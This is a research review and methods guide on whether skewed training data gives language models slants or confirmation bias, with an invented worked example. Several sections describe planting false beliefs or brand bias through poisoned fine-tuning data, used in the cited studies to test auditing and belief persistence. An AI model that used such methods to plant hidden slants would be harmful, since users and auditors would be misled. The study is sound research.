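The third control is a set of off-target questions, which show how far the slant spreads. Liao and colleagues included both this and a neutral control. VISTA is a method for auditing vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and they needed models with a known slant to test it on. They trained a separate copy of each of three models for each of five brands: Uber, Starbucks, Boeing, TikTok and Volkswagen. Each copy learned from 100 pairs with negative answers about its brand and 100 with balanced answers about unrelated topics. These are the shares of negative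 answers before and after training:

| Model | Target brand | Other four brands |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7% → 85% | 7% → 6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 6% → 56% | 6% → 6% |
| InternVL2 | 5% → 71% | 5% → 7% |

For the neutral control, Liao and colleagues trained another 15 copies on the same brands and the same amount of data, but with plain descriptions as answers. These copies gave negative answers about the target 12.7% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the untouched models and 72.3% for the negatively trained ones in the same comparison. Training itself therefore accounts for about 4 points of the 63-point increase between the untouched and negatively trained models.

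The slant did not spread to other brands, but the test covered only four, and half of each training set consisted of balanced answers about other things, which may have taught the models to confine their negativity. Political stances may behave differently. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses cases where fine-tuning on one political topic shifts a model's stance on others. Off-target questions should therefore vary in how closely they relate to the target. For quellin, they could ask whether it makes steel brittle, whether another invented coating slows rust, and whether a real coating does. Another question could be about something unrelated to metal.

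### Step 5: Run several seeds

In the cross-tuning experiment, the seed accounted for more than half of the variation in bias scores, so one run per level of skew provides only weak evidence. Three seeds at each of five levels, plus three runs on neutral text, make 18 training runs. Each seed should change the order of the documents, any random starting weights, and which documents the experimenter swaps for their twins.

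The learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the weights, needs to be the same in every run because it can change the result substantially. Sutradhar and Roger found that at one rate their model accepted a false claim only when the prompt stated it, while at twice that rate it began to accept the claim even when the prompt didn't. It is best to choose such settings in a pilot with other questions and then keep them fixed.

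A design that uses less compute includes all five levels of skew in each run, with eight of the forty questions at each level, and rotates the questions through the levels over five runs. Any quirk of a particular run then affects all levels alike. But if one-sided text teaches a model a general habit of dismissing contrary evidence, the habit will affect the 50% questions too, and comparing levels will not reveal it. Separate runs for each level are therefore safer for measuring confirmation bias.

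### Step 6: Measure slant and updating separately

The experimenter asks each question three times in fresh conversations: with no evidence, with a test result for the favoured side, and with a result against it. The two results should have identical wording except for the verdict. Four quantities follow, all in natural log odds:

- **Slant**: the log odds of the favoured answer with no evidence.
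- **Upward shift**: how far the supporting result raises them.
- **Downward shift**: how far the opposing result lowers them.
- **Asymmetry**: the upward shift minus the downward shift.

For a test that is right 80% of the time, Bayes' rule requires both shifts to be ln 4, or 1.39. Smaller but equal shifts indicate conservatism, and a positive asymmetry indicates confirmation bias.

The prompt should state how accurate the test is, because otherwise a reader who is confident about quellin could reasonably suspect that a contrary result was wrong. It should not include a user's opinion. Sutradhar and Roger also challenged their models by having the user say that authoritative references "clearly state the opposite". This is a useful test of persistence, but it mixes evidence with social pressure.

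Reading answer probabilities directly from the model is better than estimating them from sampled answers, because ten identical answers out of ten would give infinite log odds. Each question also needs several wordings, especially for base models, which answer less consistently than post-trained ones.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an experimenter trains two models, A and B, on forty questions like the one about quellin, at five skew levels with three seeds each. By coincidence, both models acquire exactly the same slants. Each number below is the average over the forty questions for one training run:

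| Skew level | Slant (A and B) | Asymmetry in A | Asymmetry in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2, −0.1, 0.2 | 0.1, −0.1, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.1, −0.1 |
| 60% | 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.0, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.0 |
| 75% | 0.8, 1.2, 1.0 | −0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 |
| 90% | 1.9, 1.5, 1.7 | 0.0, −0.1, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 |
| 100% | 2.1, 2.2, 1.7 | 0.1, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 |

Let *x* be the skew level in tens of percentage points (5, 6, 7.5, 9 and 10, with a mean of 7.5) and *y* the slant of one run. The slope of the best-fitting line is

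slope = Σ(*x* − mean *x*)(*y* − mean *y*) / Σ(*x* − mean *x*)² = 20.55 / 51 = 0.40

So each extra ten points of skew raises the log odds of the favoured answer by 0.40, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5.

The uncertainty in the slope depends on how far the runs fall from the line. The squared distances add up to 0.524. Dividing by 13 (fifteen runs minus the two numbers that define the line) and taking the square root gives a typical distance of 0.20, so the standard error of the slope is 0.20/√51 = 0.028. With 13 degrees of freedom, the 95% interval extends 2.16 standard errors either side of the slope, from 0.34 to 0.46. The interval is entirely above zero, so the slant clearly rises with the skew.

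The same calculation for asymmetry separates the two models:

| Outcome | Slope per ten points of skew | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slant, both models | 0.40 | 0.34 to 0.46 |
| Asymmetry, A | 0.005 | −0.02 to 0.03 |
| Asymmetry, B | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |

Model A has learned only a slant. Suppose that at 100% skew, supporting evidence raises its log odds by an average of 1.00 and opposing evidence lowers them by 0.97. Both shifts are smaller than 1.39, so A is conservative, but it responds almost equally to both kinds of evidence. Given the interval, going from 50% to 100% skew is unlikely to have added more than about 0.17 to the asymmetry.

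Suppose that at 100% skew, model B's log odds rise by 1.0 on supporting evidence and fall by only 0.5 on opposing evidence. Model B then shows confirmation bias, because it gives opposing evidence half the weight of supporting evidence. A test that looked only at final answers would miss this, because models A and B still favour the same answer after reading the opposing result. Both start at a probability of 0.88 for that answer, and the opposing result lowers it to 0.74 for A and 0.82 for B. A perfect Bayesian reasoner with the same starting point would also still favour it, at 0.65.

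B's result may mean that the one-sided text changed how the model responds to evidence. Alternatively, the model may always have responded less to evidence against its existing views, and the training only gave it a view on these questions. At 50% skew it had no consistent view on them, so this tendency would not have shown. To test which explanation is right, the experimenter can find other questions on which the model had a slant of about 2.0 before the training, and give that earlier version matched evidence on them. An asymmetry of about 0.5 would suggest that the tendency was already there, while one near zero would suggest that the training created it.

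The example also shows the danger of using too few seeds. With only the first seed, the slant would appear to *fall* from 0.2 at 50% to 0.1 at 60%. Three seeds are enough for the large effect in B, but narrowing the interval for its asymmetry to ±0.01 would take about 19 seeds per level. The intervals cover only random variation between training runs. To find out whether the result would hold for other questions, the experimenter should calculate a slope for each of the forty questions and see how much the slopes vary.

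In real data, the shift may not increase linearly with the skew. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact*, the smallest model preferred a consistent false rule in 53% of test pairs when that rule made up 50% of the training examples, 72% at 60%, 85% at 70% and 90% at 80%. The preference rose steeply at first and then more slowly. Part of the steepness may come from the scoring, which counts a narrow preference as a full win. Pairwise tests like this can also mislead in other ways when the false answers vary.

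### Validating a language model as judge

Probabilities are enough for yes-or-no questions, but most people want prose, and researchers usually have another language model score it. Suppose the true share of slanted answers rises from 10% to 50%, and the judge catches 90% of slanted answers while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. The measured shares are then 13.5% and 47.5%. In general,

measured shift = true shift × (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

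A judge that shares the slant will label many slanted answers neutral. If it detects only 60% of them, the same 40-point shift appears as 22 points. Errors that differ between skew levels are worse, because they can produce an apparent shift where there is none. For example, one-sided training might make answers blunter, and a judge might label blunt answers slanted.

Liao and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5.2, against two people who scored 100 random answers. They agreed on whether answers were negative or positive 91.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.87 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). Most disagreements involved the neutral score of 3, which Liao and colleagues say does not affect their results. But a judge that gives a 3 where people would give a 2 lowers the measured share of negative answers, so a check has to include neutral answers. It should also report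 hit and false-alarm rates separately for each skew level and each side.

The instructions can make a judge rely less on its own views. Sutradhar and Roger showed their judge two descriptions of the world, one in which the claim is true and one in which it is false, and asked which one the answer fitted, without revealing which was real. For political slant, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) gives the judge a left-wing and a right-wing text and asks it to place the answer between them on a five-point scale. This fixes the ends of the scale, but the midpoint will be off-centre if one text is more extreme than the other. A simple check is to swap the two sides in a sample of answers, so that "slower" becomes "faster", and see whether the scores reverse.

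### Other ways to get a false result

Repeating documents to make up for a shortage on the favoured side increases skew but reduces variety. When Slocum and colleagues trained on 2,000 distinct documents instead of 40,000 for the same number of steps, acceptance of one implausible claim dropped from 80% to 50%, while more plausible claims were largely unaffected. With the number of documents fixed at 40,000, making them more varied had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the claim in indirect ones. The experimenter should therefore remove near-copies before setting the levels of skew. The training set should also exclude all of the test evidence.

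A forced choice between "slower" and "faster" makes a model pick one even if it would otherwise have said "nobody knows". Judges can be restricted in the same way. An evaluation prompt in the study of stances spreading across topics allows only "left leaning" or "right leaning", not a balanced answer. Discarding unclear answers is also risky. On recent events, Slocum and colleagues' original model declined to answer about 50% of the time and the trained one about 20%, and they scored only the remaining answers. As with paired prompts, the experimenter should report unclear answers and refusals separately, and do so for each skew level.

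Training on a narrow set of documents can cause general damage to a model that looks like bias. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether 24 real and 24 fictional things were real. Models trained on documents about a single false claim became much worse at telling the two apart. Their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed no more than chance would explain, so those tests alone would have missed the damage. The risk is especially relevant to experiments with invented coatings, because they teach a model that unfamiliar names refer to real things.

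A damaged model may also use evidence less well, which would shrink both of its shifts. Researchers can check for this by giving the model matched evidence on off-target questions. If the shifts shrink just as much there, and equally in both directions, the training has probably made the model worse at using evidence of any kind.

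## Whether one-sided training makes a model resist contrary evidence

There is good evidence that one-sided training text gives a model a slant, but it is unclear whether it also causes confirmation bias. Models trained on a lot of text supporting a claim repeat and defend it, but a strong initial slant alone could produce both results. No published study appears to have varied how skewed the training text is and then measured whether the model responds less to evidence against its slant than to equally strong evidence for it.

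The experiments closest to this question include some that give already trained models documents contradicting what they learned. Others change what a model learns in training and then challenge the model on it.

### Stored knowledge against a written passage

In the best-known experiment of the first kind, *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked eight models questions with no documents in the prompt and had each model write out the background to its answer. They then replaced the answer with a different one, for example changing the chief scientist of Google DeepMind from Demis Hassabis to Jeff Dean, and had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting the replacement. They dropped questions on which a model changed its answer after rereading its own passage, since those answers were not stable. For the remaining questions, they put one or more passages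 in the prompt and had the model choose between its original answer, the replacement and "uncertain".

The measure is the memorization ratio:

memorization ratio = answers that follow stored knowledge / (answers that follow stored knowledge + answers that follow counter-evidence)

A model that keeps its old answer on 60 questions, switches on 30 and is uncertain on 10 has a ratio of 60/90, or 67%, because the uncertain answers drop out. These are the ratios for three of the models on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works:

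| Passages for / against the stored answer | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 2 | 8.9% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| 1 / 2 | 50.3% | 30.0% | 21.6% |
| 1 / 1 | 65.4% | 43.0% | 58.4% |
| 2 / 1 | 91.0% | 86.2% | 72.9% |
| 2 / 0 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 96.0% |

When every passage contradicted the models' original answers, they nearly always changed their answers. When one passage supported the original answer and one contradicted it, the eight models kept the original at rates between 43% and 65%, which Xie and colleagues call a strong confirmation bias.

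The label doesn't fit. Equally strong passages on opposite sides cancel out, so a fair reasoner that has to pick the most likely option would keep its stored answer every time, for a ratio of 100%. By that standard, the models abandoned their stored answers too readily. The prompt presented the supporting passage as evidence like any other, although the model had written it and it arguably added nothing new.

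A better test starts with one passage on each side and measures the effect of adding another. For GPT-4, a second supporting passage raised the log odds of the stored answer by 1.68, while a second opposing passage lowered them by only 0.62. Six of the eight models moved further towards their stored answer than away from it, which looks much more like confirmation bias. But Llama2-70B showed the reverse pattern, with a rise of 0.65 and a fall of 1.63. GPT-4's shifts were also almost equal (1.08 and 1.14) on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning. Some of the extra passages came from Wikipedia and a language model wrote others, so the two sides may not have been equally strong. The log odds were also calculated from shares of questions, which can behave differently from a model's probability on a single question.

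How a model responds to counter-evidence depends heavily on the quality of that evidence. Earlier researchers created counter-evidence by swapping names in an existing text, which could produce a sentence calling London the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument. Models mostly ignored such passages, and an experimenter could easily have mistaken that for resistance to contrary evidence in general. The order of the passages also matters. Llama2-7B had a ratio of 33% when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came last, although GPT-4's ratio hardly changed.

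### Why models defend well-known facts more

With one passage on each side, GPT-4's ratio reached about 80% on questions about the most popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views. Xie and colleagues suggest that these facts may have appeared more often in the training data, giving the model a stronger belief in them. If so, this would link training data to resistance without necessarily involving any unfairness.

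Suppose a model treats a passage as evidence of 20:1 for whatever it asserts. The passage contradicts the stored answer:

| Starting odds of the stored answer | Odds after the passage | Probability of the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 1:20 | 95% |
| 9:1 | 9:20 | 69% |
| 99:1 | 99:20 | 17% |

The model gives the passage the same weight in every row, but its acceptance of the new answer falls sharply as the starting view strengthens. A fall in acceptance at higher skew levels would therefore not be evidence of confirmation bias.

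Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, brings the popularity result up to date with 450 PopQA questions and five models, all since overtaken by newer ones. The counter-evidence was a single flat assertion, such as a sentence naming the wrong director of a film. In one condition the sentence simply came before the question. In another the model answered first, and the next message announced that a new source disagreed and gave the sentence. The table shows how often the models adopted the false answer, for the least and most viewed thirds of the subjects:

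| Model | Sentence first, little-known | Sentence first, well-known | Model answers first, little-known | Model answers first, well-known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 99% | 95% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 99% | 95% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% | 72% | 85% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% | 94% | 64% | 43% |

(The paper's discussion gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts, but in its results that figure belongs to the little-known ones.)

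Once a model had committed itself, it defended well-known facts more than obscure ones. With ten times the page views, the odds of switching were only 31% to 42% as high, depending on the model, though the effect in Gemini was not robust. A steady effect on the odds is what one would expect if familiarity strengthens the starting view while the weight of the evidence stays the same. The contrary sentence came with no source or reasons, so a well-informed reader should usually have ignored it. Most of these models seem to have a bigger problem with giving way too easily than with resisting evidence.

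The instructions had a larger effect than familiarity. When the prompt told the models to use only the document, they followed the false sentence essentially every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence in 6% of cases and DeepSeek in 71%. Experiments that compare models trained at different skew levels therefore have to keep this wording fixed, because changing it could easily outweigh the effect of the training.

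Popularity is also a poor measure of skew. Page views count today's readers, not the documents a model trained on. *LUMOS* (2026) treats exposure as something to measure in the training corpus, which is the better approach where the corpus is public. But even a perfect count of documents wouldn't measure skew. Almost every document that names a film's director names the same one, so the text is close to 100% one-sided whether the film is famous or obscure. Popularity therefore mostly changes the *number* of documents, not the *share* on each side. Popularity is also correlated with accuracy, which is itself associated with resistance to contrary evidence. When a prompt restated Llama's earlier answer and then contradicted it, the model abandoned 83% of its wrong answers but only 57% of its right ones.

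### Correcting wrong answers with real documents

In both of these experiments the counter-evidence was usually invented, and often false. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) instead collected questions that a model got wrong from memory, then gave it a genuine text containing the right answer. Across six sets of questions, the three main models kept their old wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. They sometimes gave a new wrong answer, however. On average, Llama2-7B did so 21% of the time and gave the right answer 77% of the time.

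The remaining failures followed a pattern, with models 1 to 11 percentage points more likely to keep their old answer when it appeared somewhere in the text. For example, one model answered "Beyoncé" from memory when asked who was the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. It gave the same answer after reading a text that named Coldplay as the headline act and Beyoncé as a guest. Kortukov and colleagues call this parametric bias and suggest that it is a type of confirmation bias. It would belong to the interpreting part of that bias, since the model seems to read the text in favour of its earlier answer.

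But part of the effect would appear even if models were not drawn to their old answers. A model that misreads a text and picks a name from it at random can pick its old answer only if the text contains it. The follow-up experiments don't rule this out. When the researchers masked the old answer in the text, the models gave that answer less often, by up to 1.8 points, but they rarely became more accurate. They mostly switched to a different wrong answer, which suggests that they were already having trouble reading the passage.

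The researchers also added the old answer at the end of the text, after the words "Unrelated text". Although this label marked the answer as irrelevant, adding it raised the share of old answers in Llama2-7B from 0.4% to 12.0% on one set of questions. To show that stored knowledge causes the increase, one would need to add a wrong answer that the model had not given and check whether the model gives that answer less often.

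### ConflictBank: training on text that disagrees

All of these experiments tested models without changing their training. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) changed the training in *ConflictBank*. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the answer in each with another of the same type. For example, the claim that Anne Hathaway received a Primetime Emmy Award became a claim that she received a Hugo Award. A language model then wrote supporting documents for both versions in the style of an encyclopedia, a book or a news report.

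The replacement claims came in three forms. The first asserted the new answer, the second dated it to the future (a Hugo Award in 2033) and the third attributed it to someone else with the same name, a writer. The last two don't really contradict the original, and a person can win both awards. Stating the year or the person in the question makes the intended answer clear, and it cut Llama3-70B's memorization ratio from 68% to 8% when there was a document on each side. Much of what the benchmark records as giving up stored knowledge may therefore be a sensible reading of an ambiguous question.

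For the training experiment, Su and colleagues mixed default documents, which support the original answer, with conflicting ones at ratios of 1:0, 2:1, 1:1 and 2:3. The skew level, or share of default documents, was therefore 100%, 67%, 50% or 40%. They continued pretraining each base model on each mixture for 4,500 steps and 1.06 billion tokens. Because the total was fixed, each conflicting document replaced a default one.

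With no document in the prompt, the share of original answers at 2:1 was lower than after training on default text alone, by 41.5% for a Llama model and 37.6% for Mistral-7B. The declines grew as the share of conflicting text rose. The results identify the Llama model as Llama2-7B, but the setup and appendix list the trained models as Qwen1.5-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. It is unclear which Llama model the 41.5% describes, and whether both figures are percentage points or relative declines.

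Either way, the fall is larger than a simple majority rule would predict, since an answer supported by two documents in three should usually remain the most likely choice. One possible reason is that the ratio describes the mixture as a whole, so some questions may have had several conflicting documents and no default ones. A repeat of the experiment should set the ratio separately for each question.

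When the prompt included the original evidence, the models again chose the original answer about as often as before, even in the 2:3 condition, where 60% of the training documents opposed that answer. The training had changed what the models said without a document in the prompt, but it had not stopped them from following one. However, a 60% majority is a mild skew, and with accuracy close to its maximum, a difference in how the models weighed the evidence would be hard to detect.

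### The nearest thing to a direct test

Su and colleagues then gave the trained versions of Qwen1.5-4B documents for the replacement answer. With one such document in the prompt, the version trained only on default text chose the replacement 97.5% of the time, and the 2:1 version did so 98.36% of the time. The rate stayed at about 98% in the other mixtures. With a document on each side and the conflicting one last, the rate was 77.52% without conflicting training text and 82.08% with it. (The text calls the first pair of figures the *original* answer ratio, but the accompanying figure and the argument both concern the replacement answer.)

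They conclude that a model relies more on outside documents when its training documents disagree with each other. If so, one-sided training would make models somewhat less open to outside evidence. A simpler explanation is that the training may have moved the model's starting view, because the conflicting training documents argued for the same replacement answers as the test documents. A model that has already read that Anne Hathaway won a Hugo Award needs less evidence to accept it.

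A change in starting view alone should add about the same amount to the log odds in both conditions. The results fit this explanation. The rise from 97.5% to 98.36% is 0.43 in log odds and the rise from 77.52% to 82.08% is 0.28, close enough that no other explanation seems necessary. Both rises are also small, and each mixture had a single training run on this model, so chance could account for either. The experiment does rule out a strong effect, at least for a small model and this type of fact, because the model still accepted a lone contrary document 97.5% of the time after training on only one side.

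### Claims implanted by one-sided documents

In implanted-belief experiments, by contrast, models do keep their trained beliefs when challenged. Slocum and colleagues wrote 40,000 documents for each false claim, all supporting it, and then tried several ways to argue the trained model out of it. They told the model that its recent training had included something false and to answer from first principles. They had it look for errors in a text that asserted the claim. They also had a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, argue against the claim over four turns and point out contradictions.

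Most of the claims survived all three, and the trained models often tried to persuade their opponent. When the same claims came from a prompt instead of training, the models often abandoned them. The trained claims that did not survive were ones that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

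Longer reasoning did little to make a model abandon implanted claims. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, then extended its reasoning to as many as 1,200 tokens and prompted it to look for contradictions. It reversed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one example, its reasoning included the usual advice to bake a cake at 350°F but ended with the implanted figure of 450°F. Larger models held the implanted claims at least as firmly as smaller ones.

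Sutradhar and Roger found a similar difference between training and prompting in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They trained 25 copies on 10,000 documents each, with one false fact per copy. When the user claimed that authorities disagreed, these copies kept to the fact more often than a model given the fact through a specially trained part of its prompt. That model kept to it more often than the original model with the fact written in an ordinary prompt.

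The amount of one-sided text also matters. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. In one test, they showed the models full accounts of both the true and the false version and asked which was more likely. The preference for the false account was still growing beyond 10,000 documents. This is the closest the implanted-belief work comes to measuring resistance at different amounts of one-sided text, but it varied the number of documents, all on the same side, rather than the share of documents on each side.

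Some of this resistance may be confirmation bias, but a person who is right about something also defends it against clever arguments, and we don't call that a bias. The challenges were mostly arguments, warnings and claims about what other sources say, and we can't tell how far they should have moved a fair reasoner. The models also didn't receive equally strong evidence *for* the implanted claim. The results do establish that one-sided training can make a model hold a view firmly enough to keep it through a debate, which a test of unaided answers alone would miss.

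Even so, these results differ sharply from ConflictBank's, where a single document overturned the stored answer nearly every time. Here, four turns of argument often failed to do so. The studies used different models, different amounts of text per claim and different forms of challenge. The amount of text may explain the gap, though this is only a guess. ConflictBank spread its training over a huge number of facts, while each implanted claim here had thousands of documents to itself.

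### What a direct test would need

Judging by its description, the closest work is a 2025 study that Jeripity Venkata credits to Chen and colleagues. It reportedly varied repetition, inconsistency and skew in the training data, and found that models favour stored knowledge for facts they hold with high confidence and the prompt for new facts. That would be valuable evidence that training data affects whether a model follows its stored knowledge or the prompt. As described, though, a fair reasoner with a stronger starting view would again do the same.

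Training a small model from scratch would let researchers know exactly what data it had seen. *LECAT* (2026) does this after finding that open models adapt poorly to context. It trains a 68-million-parameter model on children's stories, with added text about invented groups, such as "valins" who are poor. Researchers could use the same method to vary the share of stories in which valins are rich, although weighing evidence may be too hard for such a small model.

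Inspecting a model's internals is not yet a reliable way to tell whether it will resist contrary evidence. Researchers have identified attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another, that seem to favour either stored knowledge or the prompt. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes evidence that these heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly.

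Repeating the ConflictBank experiment with three changes would probably be the quickest way to an answer. First, researchers would measure upward and downward shifts in log odds separately, as in the quellin example. Second, they would use weaker evidence, because unequal weighting can't be detected when a passage persuades a model 98% of the time. Third, some of the opposing documents would support an answer that appears nowhere in the training text, such as a third award for Anne Hathaway. If a model trained on conflicting text also accepts that answer more readily, familiarity with the answer cannot be the reason.

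## Which kinds of skew a model absorbs

Most of the experiments so far describe skew with a single number, the share of documents on each side. ConflictBank's mixtures, for instance, differed only in that ratio. But two corpora with the same share can affect a model differently. The false documents in a corpus may all make the same mistake or each make a different one. They may read like newspapers or like novels, and a thousand of them may repeat a single report. Researchers have varied several of these properties while keeping the share constant or nearly constant.

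### Consistent and scattered errors

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* tests whether a model assigns higher probability to the right answer or the wrong one when its training text contains both equally often. Each corpus contains 5,000 maths problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduces the proportions in its text should therefore assign the correct solution half of the probability.

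In one corpus, the errors are random. The answer to 3(2x + 5) − 4x is 2x + 15, but the wrong solution might end in 2x + 11, and nothing in the problem predicts that error. In the other corpus, the wrong solutions follow a false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, which gives 2x + 5 here and causes the same mistake in every problem of its type.

The table shows how much of the probability models of four sizes gave to the correct solution. The rest went to all the wrong solutions that the error-generating program could have produced:

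| Parameters | Against random errors | Against a consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The largest of these models moderately favored the truth over random errors, and a second corpus with a different design gave almost the same figure, 59.4%. No model favored the truth over the false rule. The pattern held for bigger models with a newer architecture (418 million to 3 billion parameters). On problems they had not seen, they scored 54% to 57% against random errors and 49% to 51% against a false rule.

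Scores below 50% can have causes other than a bias toward false answers. Small models spread some probability over wrong answers that never occurred in training. Even after training on a related corpus without errors, the smallest model assigned such answers 36% of the probability. The false rule's solutions are also slightly shorter than the correct ones, and shorter text tends to have a higher probability. For problems whose correct and false solutions are equally long, the figures in the last column rise to between 47% and 49%.

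Random errors influence a model less than their frequency suggests, even when they are in the majority. With four random errors for every correct solution, an 86-million-parameter model still assigned the correct one a probability of 36%, compared with the 20% expected from proportions alone. Errors that follow a consistent false rule do not lose influence in this way.

Models also learned consistent errors from ordinary prose. In one set of Wikipedia paragraphs, a program replaced every name with a fixed substitute, so "France" always became "Japan". Models trained on an even mix of original and altered paragraphs preferred the originals in only 46% to 49% of pairs. False documents that agree with each other are therefore likely to shift a model more than the same number of false documents that disagree.

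### Why pairwise scoring exaggerates the preference for truth

Researchers often measure such preferences by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer and counting how often the correct one is more probable. This method breaks down when the wrong answer can take several forms. Suppose an error can take any of four forms, and the model cannot predict which one a problem will have:

| Model | Correct answer | Each wrong answer | Result in pairs | Correct share of the total |
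|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the proportions, four possible errors | 0.50 | 0.125 | Correct answer always wins | 50% |
| Leans towards error, four possible errors | 0.40 | 0.15 | Correct answer always wins | 40% |
| Reproduces the proportions, one false rule | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie | 50% |

The first model splits its probability evenly between the correct answer and the wrong ones, but the correct answer is four times as likely as any single wrong answer because the wrong answers share their half. The second model gives most of its probability to wrong answers and still gets a perfect score under pairwise scoring. Comparing the correct answer with the combined probability of all the wrong answers removes this distortion. Pairwise scoring is fair when the errors follow a single false rule, because there is then only one wrong answer.

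The measured preference for truth depends heavily on whether the correct solution is compared with one error or with every possible error. In the 86-million-parameter models, the correct solution beat the error from the corpus in 87.4% of pairs. It received 77.6% of their combined probability, but only 59.0% when the comparison included every possible error. The preference for truth was therefore 37 or 28 points above chance on the pairwise measures, but only 9 on the summed measure. In the smaller models, the pairwise measures showed a strong preference and the summed measure showed none.

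The flaw matters in any experiment where the number of different wrong answers varies with the treatment. It affects a question about someone's birthplace if the false documents name different towns, but not a question with only two possible answers, such as whether quellin slows or speeds up rusting. For the birthplace question, the experimenter can add up the probabilities of all the false towns, but this works only if the list is short. When the Wikipedia test allowed about 2,800 substitutes for a name, even a model trained on unaltered text gave the right name less than 6% of the total probability.

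### The compression explanation and its withdrawal

An early version of the paper attributed the preference for truth to compression. Correct solutions all follow from a few rules, which a model can store compactly, while it has to memorise random errors one by one. If so, the model should assign more probability to the truth when the system of errors is more complicated. Konstantin Krestnikov tested this prediction in two ways and then withdrew the explanation.

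The first test used several false rules for each type of problem and assigned one to each problem at random. Moving from one false rule to two raised the correct answer's success rate in pairwise comparisons from 47% to 79%, but this was because the false answers split their probability between them. The correct answer's share of the total probability hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The second test used a single false rule that required the model to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. In the 86-million-parameter models, the correct answer's share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% respectively, so it did not rise as the false rule got longer.

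A model's ability to predict the error from the problem may better explain which skews it absorbs. In another experiment, one visible digit determined which false answer the corpus gave. The share of correct answers fell to between 43% and 45%, compared with 54% to 57% when the error was unpredictable. The drop could reflect weaker arithmetic rather than a preference for the false answers, because the correct answer still held 65% of the probability in a direct comparison with the corpus's false answer.

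Consistency does not always protect an error either. The one-constant rule from the second test is as consistent as a(b + c) = ab + c, but models of every size gave more than half of the probability to the correct answer rather than the rule's answer. Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception that is backed by measurements.

### Style and source

False documents often differ from true ones in style and publisher. In the biographies experiment, Li and colleagues found that a model favoured newspaper style over novel style 64% of the time. Each fact had only one rival version, so splitting among rivals could not have inflated the score. However, the score only counts wins and does not show how strong each preference was.

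The preference varied with the type of fact, from 80% for birth dates to 55% for employers. It was just as strong when the test sentences were written in the style of a novel, so the model was not simply matching their style. In the Pythia models, the preference grew with model size.

Li and colleagues suspected that models learn to favour styles that usually agree with the rest of their training text. To test this, they gave some people extra, neutrally written biographies that agreed with either the newspaper version or the novel version. They tested the model on other people, who had one biography in each style and no neutral ones. The preference for newspapers almost disappeared when the added biographies supported both styles equally, and reversed when nine in ten supported the novels. A model can even learn such a preference from a numerical cue, such as whether an invented periodical's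 volume number is above or below 1,000.

Skewed training data about one set of questions can therefore change a model's answers to another set. Because these experiments used fine-tuning, they show that a model can learn a preference this way. They do not show that pretraining produced the original preference for newspapers.

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar explanation for how models separate truth from falsehood. On this account, reliable sources share features, such as a formal style, and a model learns to treat them as one group, or "persona". Once a prompt suggests that persona, the model answers as those sources would, even on a topic few of them covered.

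Researchers fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, on questions that invite common misconceptions, then tested it on other questions that shared no facts with the first set. Training on true answers raised the share of truthful answers from 39% to 74%, and training on false ones lowered it to 10%. Training on two ordinary question sets gave only 24% and 38%, so practice at answering questions does not explain the rise.

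Part of the improvement may be specific to the test, because "no" is often the right answer on it. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%. The evidence that untruthfulness spreads to unrelated questions is therefore stronger than the evidence that truthfulness does.

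In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on equations, each labelled with the "agent" that wrote it. Each of the four operators had a true and a false meaning. For example, the true result of combining 3 and 2 might be 5, by addition, and the false result 1, by subtraction. In one training corpus, two agents were usually right about all four operators and a third was usually wrong. In the other, each of the three was right about two operators, with little overlap. Four more agents appeared with only three of the operators, and the researchers tested what the model would predict for them on the fourth.

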